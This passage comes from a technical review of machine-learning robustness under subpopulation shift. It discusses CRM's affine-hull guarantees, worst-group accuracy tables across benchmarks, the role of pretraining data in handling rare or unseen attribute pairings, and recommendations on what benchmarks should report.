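Apart from a factor that cancels, the denominator is the probability of image $x_i$ in the training data. Dividing by it turns an average over the training images into an integral over all images, which is $Z(y,a)$. This is importance sampling, which also underlies reweighting, but CRM uses it to calculate one number per combination rather than to train the network.

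The calculation assumes that every image has some probability in every group. If very few training images resemble a waterbird on land, those few will dominate the average, and the estimate will probably be poor.

When Mahajan and colleagues changed the shares but kept the learned bias instead of using the new one, worst-group accuracy fell by 9 to 28 points, depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds it fell from 78.7% to 55.7%.

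### Which combinations are within reach

To describe when the calculation works, Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a list of zeros and ones. For Waterbirds, the four entries stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land. The missing group is then

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, land}}-\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, water}}+\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, water}}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, land}}.$$

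The discrete affine hull of the training data is the set of all combinations that equal a weighted sum of the training combinations, where the weights add up to one and may be negative. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities for every combination in the hull if the energies are additive, the classifier is exact on the training distribution and the developer knows the test shares. If the test shares are unknown, equal shares are a reasonable guess.

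With two attributes (the class counts as one), the hull is easy to find on a grid with a row for each class and a column for each attribute value. We mark the pairings that occur in training and link any two marked cells in the same row or column. For each set of linked cells, the hull contains every cell where one of the set's rows crosses one of its columns. In the collection 500/0/250/250, indoor dogs share a column with indoor cats and a row with outdoor dogs, so the three are linked and the hull also contains outdoor cats.

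Under a perfect spurious correlation, however, such as a training set of only 500 indoor cats and 500 outdoor dogs, the two marked cells share neither a row nor a column, so the hull contains no new pairing. The same is true of a training set with only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts.

Mahajan and colleagues also prove that CRM's assumption is not enough to extrapolate beyond the hull. In the collection with only indoor cats and outdoor dogs, one could add any function $\alpha(x)$ to the energy for "cat" and subtract it from the energy for "indoors". The total for indoor cats stays the same, and outdoor dogs use neither energy, so the model fits the training data equally well. But the total for outdoor cats changes by $\alpha(x)$, so the training data do not determine the model for outdoor cats. The proof concerns models that assume only additive energies, so a stronger assumption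 might allow extrapolation beyond the hull.

The hull can be large even when few combinations occur in training. With ten classes and ten settings, 19 well-chosen pairings are enough for the hull to contain all 100. With five attributes of ten values each, about 1,660 random draws from the 100,000 possible combinations are enough with a probability of at least 90%.

NICO++ easily meets the condition. Its grid has 60 classes and six contexts, and at least 64 pairings would have to be missing to split it into two unlinked parts, each with at least one class and one context. Only 23 are missing, so all of them are in the hull as long as every class occurs in training in some context.

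The other conditions are harder to meet. Every training example needs an attribute label, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation. The energies must also be additive, which is difficult to check for a group without examples. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this assumption is flexible enough for CivilComments, where one energy can measure whether a comment is toxic and another can measure which identity it mentions. But a word that is an insult only when aimed at one identity would need its own energy. In the running example, cats whose coats change outdoors in winter would also violate the assumption.

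### Removing one group at a time

Most benchmarks normally include examples of every group in training. To create missing combinations, Mahajan and colleagues removed one group from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for each group. For NICO++, they removed the 23 pairings from the validation data as well, so that no method could use them.

They compared CRM with seven other methods. Two of these, logit correction (LC) and supervised logit adjustment (sLA), also adjust the scores for unequal shares. LC uses how often each class and attribute occur together, and sLA uses how common each class is for a given attribute value. In each cell below, the first figure is the worst-group accuracy with a group missing, averaged over the choice of missing group, and the second is the accuracy on the usual version of the benchmark.

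| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | LC | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 / 62.3 | 42.3 / 87.3 | 75.5 / 88.7 | 77.3 / 89.7 | 78.7 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 / 52.0 | 67.8 / 91.0 | 57.4 / 90.0 | 57.4 / 86.7 | 81.8 / 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 / 63.0 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 68.2 / 80.0 | 63.0 / 80.0 | 73.4 / 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 / 68.0 | 34.3 / 57.0 | 54.3 / 74.3 | 55.0 / 71.7 | 58.7 / 74.7 |
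| CivilComments | 55.9 / 61.0 | 61.6 / 64.7 | 65.7 / 67.3 | 65.6 / 66.3 | 67.9 / 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 / 35.3 | 36.7 / 33.7 | 35.3 / 35.3 | 33.0 / 35.3 | 40.3 / 39.0 |

The effect of a missing group is clearest for GroupDRO, which beat ERM by 25 points on Waterbirds when all the groups were present but was no better than ERM when one was missing. With a group missing, CRM had the highest score on all six datasets, although its lead was within the margin of error on Waterbirds and on NICO++, where its standard error was 4.3 points. With no group removed, CRM did worse than GroupDRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, so its advantage on those three datasets is specific to missing combinations.

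The averages combine very different cases, so the next table shows worst-group accuracy for particular removals. Each of the two MultiNLI rows is an average over three removals.

| Missing from training | ERM | GroupDRO | LC | sLA | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor cats (MetaShift) | 49.0 | 55.3 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 78.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3 | 67.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0 | 11.7 | 72.0 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
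| Blond men (CelebA) | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 88.0 |
| One class with negation (MultiNLI) | 17.1 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| One class without negation (MultiNLI) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 38.7 | 42.1 | 48.2 |

The first row is the running example with real photographs. When training included no outdoor cats, CRM was 14 points better than the next-best method and 29 points better than ERM. For blond men, the smallest group in CelebA, its lead was 33 points.

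When landbirds on water were missing, GroupDRO was 16 points worse than ERM. One possible reason is that GroupDRO changes the class weights. Waterbirds make up about a quarter of the remaining images but two of the three remaining groups, so equal group weights would favour "waterbird", the wrong answer for the missing group. This can't be the full explanation, because equal group weights would also favour "waterbird" when waterbirds on water are missing. "Waterbird" is the right answer there, yet GroupDRO did no better than ERM.

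On MultiNLI, CRM beats GroupDRO only when a common group (one without negation) is removed. One class then appears in training only in sentences with negation, which is a severe test but unlikely in practice. When a rare group was missing, GroupDRO, LC, sLA and CRM all scored between 68% and 70%. GroupDRO's result shows that weighting the remaining groups can sometimes help a missing group indirectly, probably by weakening the link between negation and contradiction in the remaining data.

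A different mechanism may explain why LC and sLA usually did better than GroupDRO. Suppose sLA adjusts the scores during training as balanced softmax does. Every outdoor animal in the collection 500/0/250/250 is a dog, so the adjustment alone predicts "dog" with certainty outdoors. The network therefore gains nothing by learning that outdoor scenes mean dogs, and it uses the indoor photographs to learn to tell the animals apart. The effect is the same as giving outdoor dogs a weight of zero. CRM also has to predict the setting, so it continues to learn from the outdoor photographs.

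CRM's advantage is less certain because the baselines may be poorly tuned. Mahajan and colleagues tried only five random settings per method, compared with 16 in SubpopBench. Their GroupDRO scored 57.0% on the usual version of MultiNLI, 11 points below their ERM, whereas Yang and colleagues reported 76.0% for GroupDRO and Sagawa and colleagues reported 77.7%. On MetaShift, Mahajan and colleagues' ERM scored 63.0%, compared with 82.1% in SubpopBench.

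CRM's gains also come partly from redistributing accuracy between groups. On MetaShift, MultiNLI, CivilComments and NICO++, at least one other method had a higher adjusted accuracy than CRM, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. On CelebA, however, CRM's adjusted accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 86.8% for GroupDRO, so the model improved across the groups as a whole. In a version of CelebA with five attributes instead of two, CRM's lead in worst-group accuracy grew from 14 to 29 points.

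### Attribute values that never occur in training

Cats and dogs photographed under water lie outside the hull. In the notation of zeros and ones, "under water" needs its own entry, which is zero for every combination in the training data, and no weighted sum of zeros equals one. The network has never learned an energy for underwater scenes, so it cannot combine one with the energies it has learned.

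BREEDS measures accuracy on such unseen values on a large scale. Santurkar and colleagues grouped the classes of ImageNet into broader ones, so that the original classes became subclasses. ImageNet already has a hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, but this hierarchy often groups things by function instead of appearance, such as umbrellas and roofs, which are both listed as coverings. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged the hierarchy by hand so that subclasses of the same class look alike and classes at the same level are about equally specific.

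They then divided the subclasses of each class at random between training and test. This gave four tasks, with 13 to 30 classes and four to 20 subclasses per class. In the Living17 task, a model trains on two subclasses of each class and is tested on two others. All the images come from the same dataset, so differences in how people collected them are unlikely to explain a loss of accuracy. Because the division is random, neither half should be harder than the other.

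Among the standard models, whose accuracy losses mostly exceeded 30%, those with higher accuracy on the familiar subclasses kept a larger fraction of it on the new ones. Santurkar and colleagues also gave their best model, a DenseNet-121, the same two-class choice they had given people. The model beat the human annotators on familiar subclasses but did worse than them on new ones, so the larger number of classes models usually choose from does not fully explain the gap between people and models.

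The researchers tested four changes to training, none of which uses subclass labels:

- Adversarial training changes each image slightly in the direction that most increases the loss.
- Stylised training replaces the textures in the images, so that the model has to rely more on shape.
- Gaussian noise adds random variation to every pixel.
- Erase noise hides a random block of each image.

Some of these changes also lower accuracy on the familiar subclasses, so Santurkar and colleagues compared the methods by relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the new subclasses divided by accuracy on the familiar ones. A model that scores 90% on familiar subclasses and 60% on new ones has a relative accuracy of 67%. Adversarial training and erase noise helped most, but no method improved relative accuracy by more than a few percentage points. Santurkar and colleagues did not tune the methods exhaustively,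 so better settings might improve it somewhat more.

Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer on images of the new subclasses to find out how much of the loss comes from the features. Accuracy rose considerably, so the features contained useful information that the old last layer had not used. But accuracy stayed below that of networks trained entirely on the new subclasses, so the features also accounted for part of the loss. Adversarial training produced better features by this measure. On Living17, an adversarially trained network with a new last layer was nearly as accurate on the new subclasses as it had originally been on the familiar ones.

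DFR applies the same kind of fix to NICO++, but with far less data. The NICO++ validation set has at most 25 images of each pairing, while Living17 has about 1,300 of each subclass. Retraining the last layer also requires labelled examples of the new subclasses, so it can't help a model with attribute values that first appear at test time.

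## Does larger pretraining help with rare and unseen attributes?

Larger pretraining datasets can help with unseen pairings of class and attribute far more than robustness algorithms do. In SubpopBench, ERM's worst-group accuracy on NICO++ rose from 20% to 50% when a network pretrained on 3.6 billion images replaced one pretrained on 1.2 million. Later experiments suggest these gains come partly from more varied data and partly from examples of the missing pairings. Evidence about attributes that are merely rare is much more limited, and pretraining on web images helped less with chest X-rays.

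### Pretraining in SubpopBench

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same vision transformer (ViT-B) from several sets of pretrained weights. ImageNet-21K has 21,841 classes, compared with 1,000 in the usual ImageNet-1K, and SWAG consists of public Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and Yang and colleagues used only its image network.

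The table gives ERM's worst-group accuracy. The first figure in each cell is for models chosen with attribute labels and the second for models chosen without them.

| Pretraining data | Images | NICO++ | Waterbirds | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1.2 million | 20.0 / 33.3 | 51.2 / 49.4 | 40.4 / 40.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | 48.0 / 50.0 | 69.9 / 69.9 | 47.5 / 47.5 |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 50.0 / 50.0 | 82.7 / 82.7 | 48.7 / 52.5 |
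| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 400 million | 33.3 / 33.3 | 40.4 / 26.5 | 42.2 / 42.2 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 33.3 / 30.0 | 39.6 / 45.2 | 49.2 / 49.2 |

The 30-point gain on NICO++ shrinks to 17 points without attribute labels, because the ImageNet-1K baseline is then higher. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the worst pairing seems to have very few test images. Moving a ResNet-50 from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K pretraining raised the score from 25% to 40% with labels, but without labels the score was 40% with either dataset. Still, 17 points is much more than the 3.0 points that the best robustness algorithm gained on NICO++ without labels.

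The number of images can't be the main reason. SWAG has about 250 times as many as ImageNet-21K, but adds at most two points on NICO++. LAION-2B has over 160 times as many, yet the CLIP network trained on it scores 15 to 20 points lower. CLIP was also trained on a different task, so its lower score could come from the images or the task.

Yang and colleagues also tried DFR on these networks, so we can compare better pretraining directly with a better last layer. The next table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, from ERM with ImageNet-1K weights, with attribute labels.

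| Dataset | DFR, same weights | SWAG weights, ERM | SWAG weights and DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | −20.0 | +30.0 | +14.0 |
| Waterbirds | +29.2 | +31.5 | +36.3 |
| CheXpert | +29.7 | +8.3 | +32.1 |

On CheXpert, DFR corrects the model's bias against the rare class, while better features from pretraining leave most of that bias. On NICO++, where DFR has too few examples to fit a good last layer, pretraining helps more. On Waterbirds, either change alone gains about 30 points, but combining them adds little more, so they probably correct many of the same errors.

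The comparison leaves out MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, so none of its datasets is a clear case of attribute imbalance. CivilComments is the closest, and more pretraining data didn't help there. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and learned from much more text, but without attribute labels, ERM scored 61.0% with RoBERTa and 65.6% with BERT. With labels, the scores were 63.1% and 66.2%.

### Better features or the missing examples?

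Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained network on the collection with no outdoor cats (500/0/250/250). The network may still recognise outdoor cats because the pretraining data included thousands of them, or because varied pretraining, even without outdoor cats, gave it features that identify cats in any setting. The difference matters for pairings that are rare everywhere, such as penguins in autumn, because a larger web collection may also contain few of them. Yang and colleagues do not count how often the missing NICO++ pairings occur in each pretraining set, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

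Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated them by training CLIP models on mixtures they built. The attribute was image style. Every mixture included natural photographs of all the classes, and the test images were sketches of a fixed set of classes. In the table, "other styles" means clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings, which also covered the tested classes. Classes are "competing" if they are other possible answers in the test and "unrelated" if they are not.

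| Added to the natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of competing classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of unrelated classes | 27.1 |
| Other styles | 30.1 |
| Other styles, sketches of competing classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles, sketches of unrelated classes | 36.9 |
| Other styles, sketches of competing and tested classes | 44.3 |

The worst and best natural baselines for this comparison are 19.5% and 44.3%, a gap of 24.8 points. The model gained 17.4 of those points, or 70%, without seeing a sketch of any tested class. Varied data can therefore make up for much of the effect of a missing pairing, but not all of it. Kempf and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to close the remaining gap grew roughly linearly.

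Sketches of competing classes did not help, although they showed the model what sketches look like. On the same test images, accuracy was slightly lower for a partly seen style (28.1%) than for a completely new one (30.1%). Kempf and colleagues suggest the model learned that every sketch belongs to one of the competing classes, much as a model could learn from 500/0/250/250 that every outdoor animal is a dog. Sketches of unrelated classes do not create this misleading association, and adding them to either mixture raised accuracy by about seven points.

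In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch to recognise two properties of an image at once, such as shape and colour. They varied the number of pairings of these properties instead of the styles. When each property had three values and training included six of the nine pairings, accuracy was near 100% on those six, but accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on the other three.

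Training on four times as many images of the same pairings still left accuracy drops of 60–80%. But in that experiment each value occurred in only one pairing, so the new pairings lay outside the affine hull and more images could not have determined the answer. Training on more varied pairings worked much better. When training covered over three quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

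With that much variety, the features also became approximately additive:

$$u_{\text{cat, outdoors}}\approx u_{\text{cat}}+u_{\text{outdoors}},$$

where $u$ is the average feature vector. This resembles the assumption that CRM imposes on its energies, except that here the network learned the structure from the data. If the features are exactly additive and the vectors for different values are sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough to classify all the others.

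Uselis and colleagues then tested pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, by training small classifiers on their frozen features. All of them did better on new pairings than a network trained from scratch, and they kept improving as the classifier's training data covered more pairings. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape. Uselis and colleagues chose the models by their test accuracy, so a poor choice of model can't explain the remaining errors. Pretraining had made the features partly additive, but varied data for the final task still helped.

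### Pairs that seldom occur together on the web

Nobody can retrain CLIP on hundreds of millions of images for every possible pairing, but researchers can count the pairings in its training data. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did this for LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. They measured how much more often two words occur in the same caption than chance would predict:

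$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

If 1% of captions mention a cat and 0.5% mention autumn, we would expect 0.005% to mention both by chance. If the actual figure is a tenth of that, the PMI is $\log 0.1\approx-2.3$, so PMI can be low even when both words are common.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class together with something else, and used CLIP to classify the object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Larger networks trained on the same data barely narrowed the gap, from 14.8 points to 13.4. Pasting small pictures of other objects onto real photographs also produced a gap of 10 points, so the result is probably not due only to the image generator, which may draw unlikely pairs less clearly. Fine-tuning on these edited photographs cut the gap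 on them to one point but did not weaken the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated images.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They tested CLIP on images and captions whose objects had each occurred in the pretraining data, but never all together. CLIP matched images to captions almost as well for these new combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were, measured by the geometric mean of their frequencies. For objects that occur 1,000,000 times and 100 times, this mean is only 10,000, so one rare object can make CLIP less accurate on the whole combination.

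The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues count a photograph with a dog, a sofa and a lamp as new if the three never occurred together, even if every pair did. Their caption-matching test is also more forgiving than Qu and Xie's test, which requires the exact class. A model can often find the right caption by recognising only some of the objects, and it succeeds if a correct match is among its top ten. CLIP can therefore recombine familiar objects, but it still recognises them less reliably in unusual combinations.

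### When a model knows the parts

Language models show a similar gap between knowing the parts and combining them. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) follows OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, through its pretraining. The prompt contains forms made of a stem and an ending, and the model has to pick the missing form from four candidates. Its accuracy passed chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text, or 1.8 trillion in a repeat test. Hundreds of billions of tokens earlier, it could already copy the stem and work out what the endings meant. More pretraining eventually helped, but although the combinations were missing from the prompt, the pretraining text may have contained them.

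Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the pretraining text. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, then used both settings equally and included problems of every length.

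This balanced second stage failed to improve the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. At 1%, it worked even for problems of 20 operations. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 60 percentage points. A likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions the model already finds occasionally. The 1% threshold may not hold for larger models or real text, but the experiment shows that later balancing can fail if pretraining contains too little of a rare attribute.

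In a related result, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that when the fine-tuning data left out some of the individual skills, performance fell markedly on new combinations of skills but hardly changed on familiar ones.

A model built from separately trained networks may fail on a concept even when each network has learned it. Many vision-language models connect an image network to a language model through a small adapter, often a linear map. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, left a concept out of the paired images and text used to train the adapter. The combined model then failed to recognise the concept, although both networks had learned it.

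A linear map can carry over a new concept correctly only if the concept has the same relations to other concepts in both networks. Suppose the image vector for a zebra is the sum of the vectors for a horse and for stripes, but the word vectors do not add up in this way. An adapter trained on horses and stripes will then map zebras to the wrong word vector. Gideoni and colleagues tested such relations with 15,455 analogies. Text networks ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image networks less than 45%. Many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to depict, so the gap probably overstates the mismatch for animals and backgrounds. Gideoni and colleagues expect larger networks to have the same problem, because images and text contain different information.

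### Adapting a foundation model for tables

Sometimes pretraining supplies good features, but the model uses them badly for the smaller groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, describes such a case. TabPFN-3 is a model pretrained on synthetic tables. To classify a new row $x$, it compares the row with labelled training rows and lets them vote:

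$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i(x)\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_i(x)\propto\exp\!\big(k_i^\top(u\odot s(u))\big).$$

Here $v_i$ represents the label of training row $i$, $k_i$ and $u$ are the feature vectors of the training row and the new row, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of the training row's vote. The function $s$ rescales each entry of $u$ and so determines which similarities count.

The adaptation method, DR-TFM, changes only $s$, which has 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. It needs no attribute labels because it clusters the features of the training rows within each class and applies GroupDRO with those clusters as the groups. A second version replaces GroupDRO with a worst case over mixtures of predictions from different subsets of the training rows.

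In a simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the training data and two others each made up 5%. For rows from the small groups, typically 23% of the voting weight went to their own group. Adaptation raised this to 56%. The next table gives averages over five real datasets.

| Model | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Mean group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ERM | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| GEORGE (earlier method using clusters and GroupDRO) | 62.9 | 72.7 |
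| TabPFN-3, no adaptation | 47.9 | 73.8 |
| TabPFN-3, plain fine-tuning | 48.0 | 73.9 |
| TabPFN-3, DR-TFM with GroupDRO | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| TabPFN-3, DR-TFM with mixtures | 69.3 | 79.1 |

Pretraining alone raised worst-group accuracy by about three points over an ordinary network, and plain fine-tuning added almost nothing. DR-TFM added nearly 25 points. This gain came from the robust objective, because training the same 8,320 parameters with ERM gave 47.3%. Applying GroupDRO to the whole network gave 69.0%, less than changing $s$ alone, so the pretrained features were already good enough. The GroupDRO version also raised worst-group accuracy by 15 to 22 points on four other tabular models.

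These gains probably come from correcting a bias, not from learning more about rare attributes. The tasks have two classes, so a worst-group accuracy below 50% means the model usually predicts the wrong class for that group. Rarity alone would not cause this, but a rare class or a spurious correlation could. DR-TFM gained less where the initial bias was weaker. In predicting income within three US states, the GroupDRO version raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1% on average. But in Massachusetts, where TabPFN-3 already reached 77.0%, the GroupDRO version lowered worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. Like GroupDRO, the method can't give weight to a group with no training rows.

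### Medical images

On CheXpert, SWAG pretraining raised the vision transformer's worst-group accuracy by 8 to 12 points, but larger pretraining hurt the ResNet-50. Moving from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K lowered its worst-group accuracy from 59.2% to 51.4% with attribute labels, and to 45.3% without them. One reason may be that chest X-rays look very different from ordinary photographs. But the rare class in CheXpert also creates a bias that better features don't remove, so we can't tell from these results how much the type of image matters. MIMIC-CXR would be a better test because its classes are nearly equal in size.

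One of Kempf and colleagues' experiments gives a stronger reason to doubt that photographs can fill gaps in medical data. Their CLIP model recognised 50.7% of quick drawings (very simple line drawings) when its training data included drawings of that class in the same style. It recognised only 1.7% when it had seen the class in photographs and several other styles but not in quick drawings. Removing style names from the captions brought the final features of drawings and photographs closer together, but accuracy on these classes fell to 0.7%. The network still processed the drawings differently in its intermediate layers, so what it had learned about a class from photographs did not carry over. X-rays differ from photographs at least as much as quick drawings do, and photographs contain no information about how a disease looks on a different scanner or in an older patient.

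Pretraining on medical images is more promising, but it doesn't remove the need for varied data in fine-tuning. The two radiology models that Alloula and colleagues tested still benefited from a better balance of views and scanners. But not every subgroup that is rare in the earlier training data benefits from more examples in fine-tuning. In another of their experiments, patients with support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, made up less than 20% of the data in the first stage of training. Including more X-rays of these patients in fine-tuning still did not reduce the model's loss on them.

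## What should benchmarks test and method papers claim?

A method paper should claim gains only for the kinds of shift it tests, and a benchmark should separate those kinds. In a sample of 12 method papers from 2025 and 2026, eight present their subject as subpopulation shift in general, but only one tests on all three of SubpopBench's datasets for attribute generalisation. Both should also report other measures alongside worst-group accuracy. On CheXpert, reweighting with attribute labels raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2% to 75.7%, but the model's predictions of the rare class became less precise and its probabilities less accurate.

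### Report precision and calibration too

The table compares models that Yang and colleagues trained with attribute labels. "Lower precision" is the lower of the two classes' precisions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\rvert,$$

where each bin $b$ holds the $n_b$ predictions with similar confidence.

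| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Lower precision | Calibration error | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2 | 37.6 | 8.6 | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| CheXpert | ReWeight | 75.7 | 28.2 | 20.9 | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ERM | 68.9 | 71.1 | 3.4 | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | ReWeight | 71.6 | 70.9 | 4.2 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CRT | 71.0 | 71.5 | 4.1 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
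| MIMIC-CXR | LDAM | 68.6 | 70.4 | 22.0 | 77.7 | 84.6 |

About a tenth of CheXpert patients belong to the rare class. Based on the average and class-balanced accuracies, we estimate that among 1,000 patients, ERM recognises about 55 of the 100 in the rare class and wrongly assigns 86 others to it. Reweighting recognises 79 but wrongly assigns 192 others to the class. Worst-group accuracy counts the missed patients within each group, but it doesn't measure how many rare-class predictions are wrong.

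The calibration error comes instead from giving both classes equal weight. This multiplies the odds of the rare class by about nine, so a patient with a true probability of 10% gets a predicted probability of 50%. A developer could keep ERM's probabilities and predict the rare class whenever its probability exceeds 10%. In the ideal case, this would give the same decisions, and so the same loss of precision, with no loss of calibration. A paper that reports a large gain on a dataset with a rare class should therefore include ERM with an adjusted threshold as a baseline.

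Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision on representative datasets, and they call this trade-off fundamental. But the correlation is much weaker where the classes are nearly equal in size. On MIMIC-CXR, CRT improved both measures. LDAM had almost the same worst-group accuracy as ERM on that dataset but more than six times its calibration error, a difference that a table of accuracies alone would not show.

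### Vary one shift at a time, at several strengths

Most real datasets mix several shifts, so a gain on one of them can have several explanations. A benchmark can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the number of training examples and changing only one thing. The table does this for the 1,000 photographs, with groups in the order cat-indoor, cat-outdoor, dog-indoor, dog-outdoor. Every series is balanced at $k=250$ and becomes more extreme as $k$ falls.

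| Series | Training counts | At $k=50$ | At $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $500-k\,/\,k\,/\,k\,/\,500-k$ | 450/50/50/450 | Setting always matches animal |
| Attribute imbalance | $500-k\,/\,k\,/\,500-k\,/\,k$ | 450/50/450/50 | No outdoor photographs (a new value at test) |
| Class imbalance | $500-k\,/\,500-k\,/\,k\,/\,k$ | 450/450/50/50 | No dogs |
| Missing combination | $500-k\,/\,k\,/\,250\,/\,250$ | 450/50/250/250 | No outdoor cats (a new pairing at test) |

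Results at several values of $k$ would show where a method starts to help and where it stops. The last series also creates an association between animal and setting, so it is useful to compare $k=5$ with $k=0$. The association is similar in both, but only $k=5$ includes outdoor cats that a method can weight.

Papers should report the size of every group, not just the majority's total share. In the simulation that opens *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy falls to about 31% when two majority groups make up 90% of the training data. Averaging over 50 runs makes the curve reliable, but group sizes of 450/50/50/450 and 450/50/450/50 both give a 90% majority and represent different shifts.

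*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulates a shift in which only the group shares change. Two groups make up 95% and 5% of the 3,000 training examples, and 80% and 20% of the 5,000 test examples. The measure is the C-index, which describes how well a model ranks people by how soon an event will happen to them. Over 20 runs, some settings of each robust method raised the worst group's C-index but lowered the overall C-index. Outliers can't explain this trade-off, because the simulation contains none.

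Matched datasets can isolate other causes too. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) made two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset of four kinds of scene with a misleading object added to each image. The versions differ only in the added objects. In one, the object for a class is always of one kind, such as a golf ball. In the other, it can be one of three, such as a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball, so a network learns the shortcut more slowly.

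ERM's worst-group accuracy was higher with the slower shortcut, at 29.3% rather than 21.9%. But JTT fell from 63.5% to 55.8%, and SPARE, which infers groups from a network's early outputs, fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. Both methods rely on a first model that uses the shortcut before it learns the class. EIIL, which also infers groups, did slightly better with the slower shortcut, so not all group-inferring methods have this weakness. A similar pair of datasets for attribute imbalance could keep the counts the same and vary only how different the animals look outdoors.

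### Separate new pairings from new values

The same dataset can test different shifts depending on how it is split, as NICO++ shows. In SubpopBench, all six contexts occur in training, but 23 pairings of object and context don't. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting accuracy, trains on four contexts and tests on the other two, so the test contexts never occur in training.

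A third result, from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), is a worst-group accuracy of 87.4% on NICO++. In SubpopBench, ERM reached 35.0% and the best pretrained network reached 50%, so the new result presumably comes from an easier split or fewer classes. Papers should therefore list the pairings and values missing from training, and say whether the validation data include them.

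The examples within a group can also change between training and test. Jo and colleagues introduced tests of this kind, including one in which coloured digits in the rare group were rotated only at test. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) reports that results in that test varied by 8–10% between random seeds, and that tuning on unrotated validation digits made little sense. The newer paper rotates the validation digits too, which makes tuning meaningful but gives the developer information about the test shift that may not be available in practice.

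The same paper changes the makeup of one group in CivilComments, toxic comments that mention Black people. It moves 1,278 that also mention white people from training to test, and 905 that don't from test to training. Reweighting the group as a whole can't correct a change in its makeup. Benchmarks should test this kind of change separately, because a method that fails on it may still handle changed group proportions well.

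### Make test groups large enough for the claim

Suppose two models are tested on the same $n$ images from the worst group, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of those images. The 95% interval for the difference in their accuracy is roughly

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{d/n}.$$

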